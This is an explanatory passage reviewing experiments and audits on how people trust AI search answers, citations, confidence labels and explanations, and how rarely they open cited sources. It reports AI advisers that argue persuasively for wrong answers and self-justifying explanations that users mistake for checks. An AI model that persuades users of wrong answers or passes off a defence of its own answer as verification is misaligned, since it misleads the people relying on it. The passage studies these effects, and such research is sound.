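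Headline figures can also combine different kinds of faults. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study by Forum AI in which 90% of answers about elections failed "on accuracy, bias, or source selection". About 36% of them contained a factual error, so most of the failures must have involved bias or the choice of sources, which are harder to judge.

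A rising error rate can hide an increase in good answers, as NewsGuard's regular tests of ten leading chatbots show. The share of answers that repeated a false claim rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% a year later. Over the same period, the share of questions that the chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, so the share of answers that neither repeated the claim nor declined rose from 51% to 65%. However, a user who had relied on the chatbots to decline when unsure was worse off.

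### Ratings beside the citations

NewsGuard's remedy is to show readers how reliable it considers each source. In May 2026 it announced that its browser extension, which costs $4.95 a month, would display its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. Only subscribers to the extension see the ratings there.

A NewsGuard rating could help the voter in Alaska, because it might give her information about the site that the name *The Alaska Independent* does not. NewsGuard would have to publish the rating soon after the site appeared, and she would have to trust NewsGuard, since its rating is also testimony. She could check a warning that named the site's owner more easily than a score.

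Ratings help much less with misattribution. Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of the sites cited in AI Overviews was largely unrelated to whether the pages supported the claims. A good rating for *Le Point* would have been accurate, but showing it beside Meta AI's answer would have made a false story more convincing.

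## Experiments on what makes users trust a sourced answer

A link or a good rating beside a claim can make it more convincing without making it truer. Researchers can measure this effect by asking people how much they trust an answer or by observing whether they act on it. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) call the attitude trust and the behaviour reliance. People can show one without the other. A passenger might say in a survey that she distrusts AI, yet leave for the bus at the time an assistant gave her because she has no better information. Another might say he trusts the same answer but still check the timetable.

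More trust or reliance isn't always an improvement. Suppose an assistant gives ten bus times, eight right and two wrong, and a user accepts five of the right ones and one of the wrong ones. Adding links might lead her to accept all ten, which would mean her trust had risen across the board, or to accept only the eight right ones, which would mean her discrimination (her ability to tell right answers from wrong ones) had improved. An experiment that reports only average trust can't show which happened.

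### References and AI labels

In spring 2024, Li and Aral showed 4,927 American adults nine answers that Google's AI had written on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines (*Human Trust in AI Search*, 2025). Every group read the same text. One group saw it as an ordinary search result and thought no AI had written it, another saw it with an AI label, and a third saw the AI version with clickable references. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and Li and Aral combined the five ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7. Participants also said whether they would share the answer with a friend. The study therefore measures stated trust and willingness to share, but not reliance, since nobody had to act on an answer.

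The table compares several versions with the plain AI version.

| Change to the plain AI version | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-search label instead of AI label | +0.043 | +0.141 |
| References | +0.091 | +0.121 |
| Colours marking more and less certain statements | −0.157 | −0.179 |
| Explanation of how AI search works | −0.011 | +0.011 |

These effects are small. Average trust would rise by 0.091 if one score in eleven went up by a point and the rest stayed the same.

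The lower trust in AI-labelled text may not be real. The main analysis treated one person's nine scores as if nine people had given them, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Li and Aral also ran a check that avoids this problem. They randomly shuffled participants among the groups many times and counted how often the shuffled groups differed by as much as the original ones. For the label's effect on trust, this happened 27% of the time. The label's effect on sharing passed this check, as did the effects of references on trust and sharing. About a third of the participants had never used AI search, so any wariness about the label may also have faded since.

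Li and Aral tested whether the quality of the references mattered by replacing one reference in some answers with a bad one, usually a broken link but sometimes a working link to an irrelevant page. Trust in these answers was 0.021 points lower, which could easily be chance. Participants spent about six seconds longer on each page when it had references, but the extra time doesn't seem to have helped them notice the bad ones. Only one link per answer was bad, so the experiment doesn't show that people would trust an answer whose links all failed.

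One of Google's unaltered answers had a bad reference. Its suggestions for fighting inflation included raising government spending and cutting taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and it cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Showing the references significantly raised trust in that answer too.

### Citations chosen at random

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people each ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, some saw one, and some saw five. Each citation was a numeral that showed a web address when the participant moved the mouse over it. Some participants got relevant addresses, while others got addresses picked at random from the citations for earlier participants' questions. ChatGPT wrote each answer first and the system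 then searched Google for pages that matched it, so even the relevant citations did not show where the answer came from.

People gave higher ratings to answers with citations, but five citations did no better than one. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raised trust, but their evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. Random citations earned lower ratings than relevant ones, and the paper doesn't report how all answers with random citations compared with answers that had none. It does report that answers whose random citations participants had checked averaged 7.55, while answers without citations averaged 7.73, a difference that was not significant. The comparison of zero, one and five citations is also weakened, like Li and Aral's main analysis, by treating every rating as if it came from a different person.

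Participants checked the citations of 193 out of 1,976 answers, about 10%, and tended to trust those answers less. This is only a correlation, because Ding and colleagues did not assign anyone to check. Participants may have checked because they already had doubts. The researchers favour this explanation, drawing on Annette Baier's view that trusting someone involves not monitoring them. A surprising answer could also have caused both the checking and the low rating. "Checking" meant only moving the mouse over a numeral, which reveals a page's address but not its contents. To find out whether checking lowers trust, researchers would have to tell a random half of the participants to check.

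The random citations provide some causal evidence about bad citations, but not about checking in general. Random and relevant citations looked identical until somebody moved the mouse over them. Unless the two groups differed by chance, seeing irrelevant addresses must have lowered some people's trust, either in the answer they were reading or in later ones. Li and Aral's participants had less opportunity to notice a problem, because they had to click the one bad link to discover it.

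### Confidence labels and source icons

Another possible aid is a label that shows how confident the assistant is. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested several such labels on 5,151 American AI users. Each participant saw a screenshot of one conversation in which a chatbot answered a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some saw a right answer and others a wrong one, such as a dose that started at 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg.

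Some screenshots included a high- or low-confidence label, some a percentage (85% or 30%), some icons of sources, and some both icons and confident or doubtful wording. A control group saw none of these. Participants rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot on five-point scales. They couldn't click on the sources and had no decision to make, so the study did not measure reliance.

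The researchers labeled answers as high or low confidence without regard to whether they were right. People rated high-confidence answers 0.15 points more accurate than low-confidence ones, whether or not the answers were right. Right answers scored only about 0.15 points higher than wrong ones, so an arbitrary label affected people's judgment about as much as the truth of the answer did. Labels might be more useful in a real assistant if it were more often right when it showed high confidence, but users would still need some way to know whether it was.

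Source icons did not significantly raise trust or perceived accuracy compared with the control group. This doesn't contradict Li and Aral, because the icon and control groups together had only about 1,040 people and could easily have missed an effect as small as theirs. Li and Aral's experiment also used working links rather than pictures of links.

Warren and colleagues then told participants whether the answer was right. The effect of the aids on trust disappeared, which is unsurprising because participants no longer needed help judging the answer. But average trust fell further among people who had seen a high-confidence label than among those who had seen a low-confidence one.

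Another problem with percentages is that users can interpret them differently. When the researchers interviewed eight users, some took "85%" to be the chance that the answer was right. Others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One interviewee thought high confidence meant that the assistant had already double-checked, so she wouldn't need to, which means that even honestly reported confidence could mislead her.

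### Helping people choose the better of two answers

An honest description of an answer's weaknesses may help users more than a general label. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) asked crowd workers which of two answers they trusted more, then asked again after showing them an explanation beside each answer. One answer in each pair was based on relevant passages that covered the question well, and the other on the model's training alone or on passages about just one aspect of the topic.

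Łajewska and Balog tried three kinds of explanation, each in 100 comparisons. Workers trusted the better answer more in 84 of the 300 comparisons before the explanations and in 165 afterwards.

| Explanation | Beside the better answer | Beside the worse answer | Switches from worse to better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links for each statement | Passages linked to the statements they support | A warning that readers can't reliably check the individual claims | 27 |
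| Sources for the whole answer | A list of supporting passages | A notice that the answer has no traceable origin | 23 |
| Coverage | A note that the answer covers several aspects | A note that it may miss important points, with the missing topic named | 19 |

The last column is a poor basis for ranking the explanations because the differences are small and each kind of explanation came with different questions. Links mostly accompanied factual questions, such as how Ponzi schemes compare with similar frauds, while the questions accompanying explanations about coverage included which Marvel film is best. Some workers commented that sources don't matter for questions of taste.

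The main result is promising but needs a larger test. Only 21 workers took part, and six made 180 of the 300 comparisons. Nobody compared a pair twice without seeing an explanation in between, so some workers may have changed their minds simply because the researchers asked again. The "better" answers were better sourced and more complete, but not necessarily more accurate.

The explanations also made the choice fairly easy, since they described the worse answer as untraceable or incomplete. A commercial assistant that writes from its training and then attaches links would show links with either kind of answer. Even with these warnings, workers did not prefer the better answer in 135 comparisons, often because the worse one seemed clearer or more practical.

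### Reading the source or reading a verdict

Irons and colleagues measured both trust and reliance in the same 162 participants. They showed them answers that an AI system had apparently extracted from three articles about threatened animals, and asked them to mark each answer as correct or incorrect. About 30% of the answers were wrong. For example, one wrong answer gave Alberta instead of Scotland as the location of a study on protecting capercaillie, a kind of grouse.

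One group of participants could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third saw an explanation written by a language model. The researchers had told the model to justify the answer, but it sometimes explained why the answer was wrong instead, and they kept those explanations.

The final two rows of the table do not appear in the paper but follow from its averages.

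| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Trust in the AI's answers (1–7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Answers judged correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |

To calculate those rows, let *r* be the share of right answers that a group accepted and *w* the share of wrong answers that it accepted. For the group with explanations:

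0.7*r* + 0.3*w* = 0.865 (all the answers it accepted)

0.7*r* + 0.3(1 − *w*) = 0.808 (all the answers it judged correctly)

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.6*w* − 0.3 = 0.057, so *w* is about 60% and *r* is about 98%. These figures are approximate because 30% was only the average share of wrong answers.

The explanations raised trust and reliance but made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. People who saw the explanations accepted right answers only 39 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with 65 points for those who saw the full article and for those who saw the three paragraphs. The three paragraphs saved time but also made people more suspicious, so that group rejected more right answers than the group with the full article.

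Overall accuracy does not reflect most of this. It did not differ significantly between the groups, because 70% of the answers were right and someone who accepted everything would have scored 70%. If only 10% of the answers had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, explanations would have looked like the best aid. The group with explanations would still have missed most of the errors, but it would have judged about 92% of answers correctly, compared with 89% for the group with the full article.

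The experiment's setup unfairly favored the explanations. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it seemed correct, but they had actually asked that AI to defend the answer. An AI asked to check the answers honestly might have done less harm. But an assistant that explains its own answer also tends to defend it, and users may well mistake the explanation for a check.

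Accuracy suffered most for answers that listed several items or summarized a finding. For short facts such as a study's location, the three groups were about equally accurate. For the longer answers, the group with the full article was significantly more accurate than the group with explanations. It was also somewhat more accurate than the group with paragraphs, but not significantly so. Three paragraphs may not contain everything that a summary draws on. These results were exploratory, but they suggest that a short extract helps less with answers that combine material from many places.

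### Learning whether an adviser is reliable

A user might not need to check every answer if she could learn which assistants to rely on. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn this from experience. People discussed reasoning questions, mostly in physics, probability and logic, with an AI adviser that argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned to it. The researchers measured reliance by whether people adopted the adviser's answer. They did not test answers with citations.

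In one experiment, 420 students answered 30 questions, each with two possible answers, and then received advice on five of them. About half of the students discussed the questions with the adviser. On the first four questions, the adviser always argued for the right answer or always argued for the wrong one. Some students learned the correct answer after each question, and others received no feedback. The fifth question was one the student had already answered correctly, and students' confidence in those answers averaged 95%. The adviser then argued for the wrong answer, whatever its record on the first four. The table shows how many of the students who discussed the questions with the adviser switched to that wrong answer.

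| | Adviser accurate on the first four questions | Adviser inaccurate on the first four questions |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, students learned to rely on the accurate adviser much more than on the inaccurate one. Without feedback, they failed to learn which adviser was inaccurate. They followed the inaccurate adviser slightly more often (48% versus 38%), but the difference was not significant, so the experiment doesn't show that people prefer bad advice.

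The 67% is also an error rate. Two-thirds of these students gave up a right answer they had been nearly sure of because an adviser with a perfect record argued against it. Giving weight to such a record is reasonable, but it didn't help them recognize the one answer that was wrong. Feedback improved their judgment of advisers more than their judgment of individual answers.

Other students received a one-line hint with no argument. With feedback, 25% followed the wrong hint on the fifth question if the earlier hints had been right, and 6% if they had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. Overall, conversation was much more persuasive than hints, at 42% compared with 17%.

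But conversation also let students assess the adviser's arguments. During the first four questions, among students without feedback, the adviser persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. For bare hints, the figures were 25% and 32%. So students could often resist a bad argument on a subject they felt sure about, but they didn't become more suspicious of the adviser afterwards. This comparison was exploratory, and the questions students had confidently got wrong may differ in other ways from those they had confidently got right.

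In an earlier experiment in the series, students apparently noticed some difference in an adviser's accuracy, but it didn't affect whether they followed the advice. The experiment had 128 students and gave them no feedback. On the last question, which they felt unsure about, the adviser persuaded 90% of students after being right four times and 89% after being wrong four times. Asked how often the adviser had been wrong, on a scale from 1 to 7, students gave the accurate one 3.0 and the inaccurate one 4.0.

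Students also seem to have trusted the adviser from the start and lost trust only when feedback showed them its mistakes. In the last of the four experiments, in which everyone received feedback, an AI adviser persuaded participants in 83% of conversations and human advisers did so in 65%. The researchers did not tell participants which kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those with the AI guessed correctly. Li and Aral's participants may have rated AI-labelled text slightly lower, but that is no reason to expect people to resist an AI's arguments.

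Users of AI search often get no such feedback. A parent who keeps a sleepy child awake, for example, will probably never learn that she didn't need to. By opening the cited page, she could check whether it supports the answer, but not whether the answer is accurate.

### Where an aid improved discrimination

The studies differ in what they measured as well as in what they tested.

| Study | Measure | Whether the aid helped people tell good from bad |
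|---|---|---|
| Li and Aral | Trust ratings, willingness to share | No clear sign that people noticed bad references |
| Ding and colleagues | Trust ratings | Somewhat, since random citations earned lower ratings than relevant ones |
| Warren and colleagues | Trust and accuracy ratings | No, high confidence raised ratings of right and wrong answers alike |
| Łajewska and Balog | Choice of the more trusted answer | Yes, when the explanations were truthful |
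| Irons and colleagues | Trust ratings and reliance | The article and paragraphs worked much better than explanations |
| Jones and colleagues | Reliance, with ratings afterwards | Feedback helped people tell reliable advisers from unreliable ones |

Where the experiments overlap, they all show that people trust an answer more when it appears to have support, and are poor at noticing when that support is bad. References, citations, confidence labels and a model's explanations all increased trust, though references and labels increased it only slightly.

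The aids that helped participants tell good answers from bad ones contained information that depended on whether the answer was good. A truthful warning appeared only beside the worse answer, the paragraphs from an article about Scotland gave participants a reason to reject "Alberta", and feedback showed which adviser had been wrong. A bracketed citation number looks the same whether or not the cited page supports the sentence, so until someone opens the page, the number can only raise or lower trust in good and bad answers alike. A 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues fits this pattern. According to Warren and colleagues' summary, people who checked the sources became better at deciding when to rely on an AI's answers, although they still accepted some wrong ones.

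Users' ratings were a poor guide to which aids helped them. Participants in Irons and colleagues' study trusted all three aids about equally, with average ratings between 5.5 and 5.7 out of 7. They rated the model's explanations as more useful than the full article, even though the explanations led them to accept more than twice as many wrong answers.

Irons and colleagues excluded participants who usually didn't open the aid they were given, so their results describe people who looked at the evidence. In Ding and colleagues' study, by contrast, participants were free to ignore the citations and looked at them for only about one answer in ten.

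## How often users open the sources

People using Google at home seem to open cited pages even less often than Ding and colleagues' participants looked at citations, but the exact rate is less certain than it appears from the published figures.

### Browsing logs

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the March 2025 browsing of 900 American adults who agreed to have it recorded. About 18% of their searches produced an AI Overview. On pages with an overview, people clicked on one of its cited sources in about 1% of visits and on an ordinary search result in 8%. On pages without one, they clicked on a result in 15% of visits. They also ended their browsing session more often after seeing an overview (26% of visits, compared with 16%).

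The 1% figure is rough because the researchers did not have the pages people had seen. They repeated the searches on April 10–11, saved up to three cited links from each overview, and checked whether the next page a person had visited was among them. But Xu and colleagues found that the set of pages an overview cites nearly always changes from one day to another. The researchers would have missed a click on a cited page in early March if the April overview cited other pages. On balance, 1% is probably too low, although some clicks on ordinary results may have counted as clicks in the overview because both linked to the same page.

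The logs also can't show that overviews made people click less. Google shows overviews more often for long searches and questions, and people may behave differently after those searches even without an overview. The difference remained when the researchers accounted for the wording of the search and each person's habits, but only an experiment could rule out other causes.

### An experiment that hid the overviews

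Agarwal and Sen (2026) ran that experiment in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. In January and February 2026, 1,065 Americans installed a Chrome extension and kept using Google as usual for up to two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed any AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. More than 95% of these people noticed no change or weren't sure whether there had been one.

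| | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to other websites per 100 searches | 38 | 61 |
| Searches without any such click | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks per 100 searches, overview at the top of the page | 32 | 60 |
| Clicks per 100 searches, overview lower down | 68 | 69 |
| Clicks per 100 searches that triggered no overview | 63 | 66 |

Overviews therefore cut clicks by about 38% when they appeared. Agarwal (2026) revised this to 39.8% in the abstract for a July seminar. The last row is a check on the method, because the extension changed nothing on those pages. The two groups behaved much the same there, as expected. Overviews lower down the page had no detectable effect, but Google decides where to put them, so those searches may have been different from the others.

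A study using another method also suggests that overviews reduce visits to sources. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) compared the English Wikipedia, which has many readers in the United States, with the German and French editions, whose readers are mostly in places that did not yet have overviews. According to Xu and colleagues, it found that overviews reduced traffic to English articles by about 15%.

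Most of the clicks missing in the 38% drop were probably for finding an answer rather than confirming one, so the figure doesn't measure a fall in checking. Someone who wants to know when a museum closes has to open a page if Google gives only links, but she can stop at the overview if it includes the closing time.

Agarwal and Sen did not report clicks on overview links separately, but their averages set an upper limit. With an overview at the top, people made about 32 clicks per 100 searches, about 22 of them on the ranked results. That leaves about ten for everything else on the page, including the overview's links. The overview's links probably got far fewer, because people whose overviews were hidden also made about 15 clicks per 100 searches outside the ranked results. The true rate for cited sources may therefore lie between Chapekis and colleagues' 1% and roughly 10%.

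In a later summary, *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen add that people who clicked through spent about as long on the websites whether or not they had overviews. If many of those with overviews had clicked only to confirm one sentence, their visits would probably have been shorter.

A third group had to use Google's conversational AI Mode. They made 36 clicks per 100 conversations, while the group using ordinary Google made 52 per 100 searches. The click rate for AI Mode would have been even lower if each message, rather than each conversation, had counted as a search. But many people in this group removed the extension or found a way round it, so the result describes only those willing to keep using AI Mode.

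### Students who had a reason to check

People may not open links because nothing has made them think about accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 undergraduates ask nine assistants questions, such as why leaves change colour in the fall, and judge how accurate each answer was. The researchers gave no instructions about the references.

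Hover and click rates were below 25% for every assistant. ChatGPT had the highest, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for assistants with poor references.

The paper's main text does not define these rates, so they are hard to interpret. If 12% is the share of answers for which a student clicked on anything, students rarely checked. If it is the share of references clicked, students checked fairly diligently, since ChatGPT gave 9.5 references per answer on average and 12% of that is more than one click. Ouyang and Narechania interpret the rates as low and call the study preliminary. With only 12 students, differences between assistants mean little.

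*Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why people don't open the sources. The researchers asked 20 students to think aloud while using Microsoft's Copilot to look up the health effects of a cooking ingredient and to plan a day out. Citations made the answers seem more trustworthy, and the students usually felt no need to open them, especially if an answer seemed plausible. One said she didn't want to spend more time once she had the information she needed. Seymour and colleagues suggest that students are used to academic papers, in which they expect citations to be accurate.

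Even opening a source may not help unless the reader looks for the claim in it. One student asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme and opened a citation whose address ended in ".org.uk". She took this as a sign of legitimacy and thought the page belonged to a part of Britain's National Health Service. It advertised training in how to talk to people in distress, which she noticed only when the interviewer asked what the page was about. "Thyme" was part of a mnemonic. She still thought the answer was probably right, because excessive bleeding seemed a logical drawback, but she began to wonder.

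The students also said they would check anything with real consequences before acting on it, but the study didn't test whether they would. Many planned to check with a search engine, but Copilot bases its answers on a Bing search, so another search may return the same pages Copilot used.

### How the display of sources changes what people do

He and Liu (2026), in *Seeing to Think*, tested whether a different layout would get people to look at sources more. They had 372 Americans use an AI assistant to write a short essay on a policy question, such as whether the US government should provide universal health care, citing at least four sources. Each participant saw the sources in one of four ways: in a list they had to unfold, on a card that appeared when they hovered over a citation number, at the foot of each answer, or in a sidebar next to the sentences they supported.

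| Display | Hovers over numbers and cards | Times a participant opened a source | Seconds spent reading sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folded list | 24 | 4.5 | 69 |
| Pop-up card | 23 | 1.2 | 23 |
| Foot of the answer | 36 | 2.2 | 41 |
| Sidebar | 41 | 2.6 | 52 |

Users hovered over sources most in the layouts that kept them visible, but a mouse crossing a sidebar full of cards registers hovers whether or not anyone is reading. They opened sources most often with the folded list, probably because clicking was a quick way to find out what a source was. Users with pop-up cards could see the title, website and a short extract without clicking. That may be enough to check a claim if the extract contains it, though nobody measured how often it did.

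People with pop-up cards opened sources only 1.2 times on average but had to cite at least four, so they must have cited an average of at least 2.8 sources without opening them. Much like Singha Roy and colleagues' research agents, they relayed claims from pages they had seen only in extract. The layout had no significant effect on trust in the assistant.

### What people say they do

People report clicking on sources much more often than the logs show. For the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries. Among those who had seen AI answers in search results, 33% said they always or often clicked on the links, 37% said they sometimes did, and 28% said they rarely or never did. Half said they trusted the answers, and many said they checked answers about health or politics.

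If the people who said "always or often" opened a link for only half the AI answers they saw, and nobody else ever opened one, people would still open links for about 16% of answers, assuming everyone saw equally many. That is well above the 1% in the American logs and the limit of roughly 10% implied by the field experiment. The survey covered other countries too, so the comparison is loose, but people probably overstate how often they click. This may be an honest mistake, since an answer that led someone to open a link is easier to remember than the dozens she only glanced at.

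Survey figures also depend on whether they include people who don't use chatbots for news. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 4% of people in 27 markets always or often click through from chatbots to the original news. Only 9% of those surveyed used chatbots for news. Among these users, the share was 42%, according to the GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported the 4% figure under the heading "Almost nobody clicks through to original sources".

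The level of trust also depends on which group is counted. Only 20% of all respondents trusted news from chatbots, but 44% of chatbot users did, compared with 17% of non-users. Chatbot users who click through are also more likely than search users to do so to verify the news or find out about the source, though their most common reason is to get more detail (51%). Some people evidently use links to check the news, even if they do so less often than they say.

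In a British survey, a lower share of ChatGPT users, one in four, said they click through to links (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*). The polling company Ipsos ran the survey for the AOP, an association of online publishers whose members want people to visit their sites.

### Who gets the blame for a false summary

If few readers open the links, few will find out whether an error came from the news outlet or the assistant. A reader who learns only that Meta AI's story about Ukrainian soldiers in France was false may well blame *Le Point*, the outlet it cited. If she learns that *Le Point* published no such report, she might blame Meta AI for inventing it.

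There is little survey evidence on this. Ipsos' *Generative AI and Audiences*, based on a survey of 2,000 people in the UK, found that people hold media brands directly responsible for AI in the media. But that survey concerned AI that media companies use themselves. A broadcaster can decide whether to publish AI-written summaries on its own website, but it has little control over what ChatGPT attributes to it. Readers who blame the broadcaster for its own summaries may or may not blame it for what ChatGPT attributes to it.

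### Overreliance or good sense

When users rarely open sources, it looks like overreliance, and sometimes it must be. Xu and colleagues found at least one unsupported claim in more than half of the overviews they audited, so people who never open a source will accept some claims that the cited pages don't contain. Students in Ouyang and Narechania's study had to judge accuracy, but still seem to have relied mostly on whether an answer sounded right. Sounding right is a weak test of accuracy, since participants in Warren and colleagues' study rated right answers only slightly more accurate than wrong ones.

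It can be sensible not to open the sources. Someone who has forgotten an actor's name will often recognise it on sight, and someone idly curious about autumn leaves loses little if the answer is slightly wrong. For searches like these, opening a page is usually not worth the time.

In Agarwal and Sen's survey, people with and without overviews were equally satisfied and thought the information equally good. This doesn't establish the more relaxed view, because people who make a mistake without noticing it, such as needlessly keeping a child awake, can still be satisfied.

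People comfortable with AI tools made about 14 fewer clicks per 100 searches than other people when overviews were visible, but the gap nearly vanished when the overviews were hidden. These users may be better at recognising when an overview is good enough, or they may just be less careful.

To distinguish overreliance from good sense, researchers would need to know whether each answer was right, whether its sources would have exposed any error, how much was at stake, and what the user ended up believing. Sensible users should open sources more often for a drug's dose than for an actor's age, and they should rarely end up with a false belief that matters when they don't click. If users are overrelying, many will accept serious errors that a glance at the source would have corrected.

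None of the studies collected all of this. An extension like Agarwal and Sen's could save each overview as it appeared, so no one would have to reconstruct it weeks later. Auditors could then check its claims, and researchers could ask the user the next day what she had concluded and done. They would also need to ask whether she had checked the advice in some other way. A parent who reads an overview and then phones a nurse has checked the advice well, but the log records only that she clicked on nothing and ended her session.

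## How much to believe a relayed claim and when to check it

An assistant tells a passenger that the last bus leaves at 10:40 pm and links to the bus company's timetable. Whether she should open the link depends on how likely the time is to be wrong and how much trouble a mistake would cause her. She can estimate both in rough numbers.

A user's trust in an assistant is calibrated if about 90% of the claims she is 90% sure of are true, about 60% of the claims she is 60% sure of are true, and so on. If 90% of what an assistant writes is true, someone who is 99% sure of all of it trusts the assistant too much, and someone who is only 50% sure trusts it too little.

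Calibration alone is not much use. If an assistant is right nine times out of ten, a user who is 90% sure of every claim is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which claims to doubt. To do better, she has to believe some claims more than others, so she needs to know where the errors come from.

### Three numbers

A relayed claim can be true in two ways. The source may have made the claim and been right. Or the source may never have made it and the claim is true anyway, as when a model recalls the correct bus time from its training and links to a page that doesn't give it. Three numbers therefore determine how likely the claim is to be true:

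- *f* is the chance that the source made the claim.
- *r* is the source's reliability, meaning the chance that the claim is true if the source made it.
- *b* is the chance that the claim is true if the source did not make it.

Adding the two ways together gives:

P(true) = *f* × *r* + (1 − *f*) × *b*

We can use the support rates from the two audits of AI Overviews for *f*. For illustration, suppose that sources are right 95% of the time (*r* = 0.95) and that a claim missing from its source is as likely to be false as true (*b* = 0.5).

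Xu and colleagues found support for 89% of claims. At that rate, the sources would have made 890 out of 1,000 such claims. If 95% of those are true (about 845) and half of the other 110 are true (55), about 900 of the 1,000 claims would be true, so a user should be about 90% sure of each. The same calculation gives 76% with Agnoli and colleagues' estimate of 56.7% for health questions.

The table adds the results for a higher value of *b*.

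| Support rate used for *f* | P(true) if *b* = 0.5 | P(true) if *b* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.89 (trending searches) | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 0.567 (health questions) | 0.76 | 0.93 |

In the last column, the model is right 90% of the time even when its sources don't address the claim, so 93% of its claims are true although more than four in ten of its citations lack support. Rearranging the formula as *b* + *f* × (*r* − *b*) shows that better support improves accuracy only to the extent that sources are more reliable than the model's unsupported claims. Raising *f* from 0.567 to 0.89 adds nearly 15 percentage points when *b* is 0.5, but less than two when *b* is 0.9.

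### A rough measurement of *b*

Neither audit measured *b*, but *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports figures that come close to doing so. It is the company's own account of the audit that *The New York Times* featured in April. Oumi ran Google searches for questions from SimpleQA, a collection of more than 4,000 difficult factual questions with known answers. It assessed 1,609 overviews, using GPT-5 to judge the answers and an unreleased successor to HallOumi to judge the support. About 91% of the overviews answered the question correctly. The next table divides the 4,876 claims in these overviews.

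| | In overviews with the right answer | In overviews with the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 63% | 4% |
| Unsupported claims | 29% | 4% |

So 88% of unsupported claims (29 of every 33) came from overviews that answered correctly, compared with 94% of supported claims (63 of every 67). If these shares were good substitutes for *b* and *r*, an unsupported claim would be only slightly less reliable than a supported one.

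They are imperfect substitutes, because Oumi checked whether each overview answered the question, not whether each claim in it was true. Asked for the year of a battle, an overview could get the year right but name the wrong general, or get only the year wrong. Google also objected that the questions were unlike real searches and that some of the "known" answers were wrong. Even so, 0.5 looks pessimistic for short factual questions, though it may not be for medical advice, given how often the health overviews made claims that doctors had warned against.

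Oumi also compared overviews from late 2025 with overviews from early 2026, after Google changed the underlying model. On 158 questions, the share of right answers rose from 89% to 94%, while the share of overviews that were both right and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%. The rise in accuracy amounts to about eight questions and could be chance. The two results are still compatible, because accuracy can rise while *f* falls if *b* rises enough.

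### What the sum assumes

The formula only combines three numbers that the user supplies. Any error in the result comes from those numbers, and all three are hard to know.

A support rate only approximates *f*. It can be too low because the bus company may give the time on a page that the assistant didn't cite, so the claim counts as unsupported even though the company made it. It can also be too high, because a program may count a claim as supported when the cited page makes a weaker one. The passenger also wants to know about one bus time, and an average that mixes bus times with film casts and football results is a poor guide to it.

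The publisher's general reputation is not enough to estimate *r*, because even a good publisher's page may be out of date. A system that writes its answer first and then searches for a page that agrees may also pick the one careless page among many careful ones, so the pages it cites may be less reliable than their websites usually are. A famous publisher's name is also little guarantee that the page supports the claim, so *f* and *r* need separate estimates.

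The formula doesn't account for omissions, the main weakness of the health overviews. A patient could be justified in being 95% sure of each sentence in an answer that leaves out the warning she needed.

### When reading the cited page pays

With *f* = 0.89, *r* = 0.95 and *b* = 0.5, about 100 of every 1,000 claims are false. About 55 of these are the relay's errors, because the source never made the claim, and about 45 are claims the source made and got wrong. Reading the cited page can expose only the relay's errors, because the source's errors appear on the page too.

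Suppose reading the page takes two minutes and exposes every relay error. On average, each check then saves 0.055 of whatever a mistake would cost. It pays if that saving is more than two minutes, which happens when a mistake would cost more than about 36 minutes (2 ÷ 0.055). In general, a check pays when:

cost of a mistake > time to check ÷ [(1 − *f*) × (1 − *b*)]

The harm of a mistake here means the time a user would willingly give up to avoid it. If missing the last bus means an hour's walk home, the passenger should check the timetable. Somebody who wants to know which actor played a minor villain shouldn't bother. A drug's dose is worth checking, because on any realistic estimate the harm of a serious mistake would reach the threshold.

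The threshold moves a good deal with the other numbers.

| | If *b* = 0.5 | If *b* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| *f* = 0.89 | 36 minutes | 3 hours |
| *f* = 0.567 | 9 minutes | 46 minutes |

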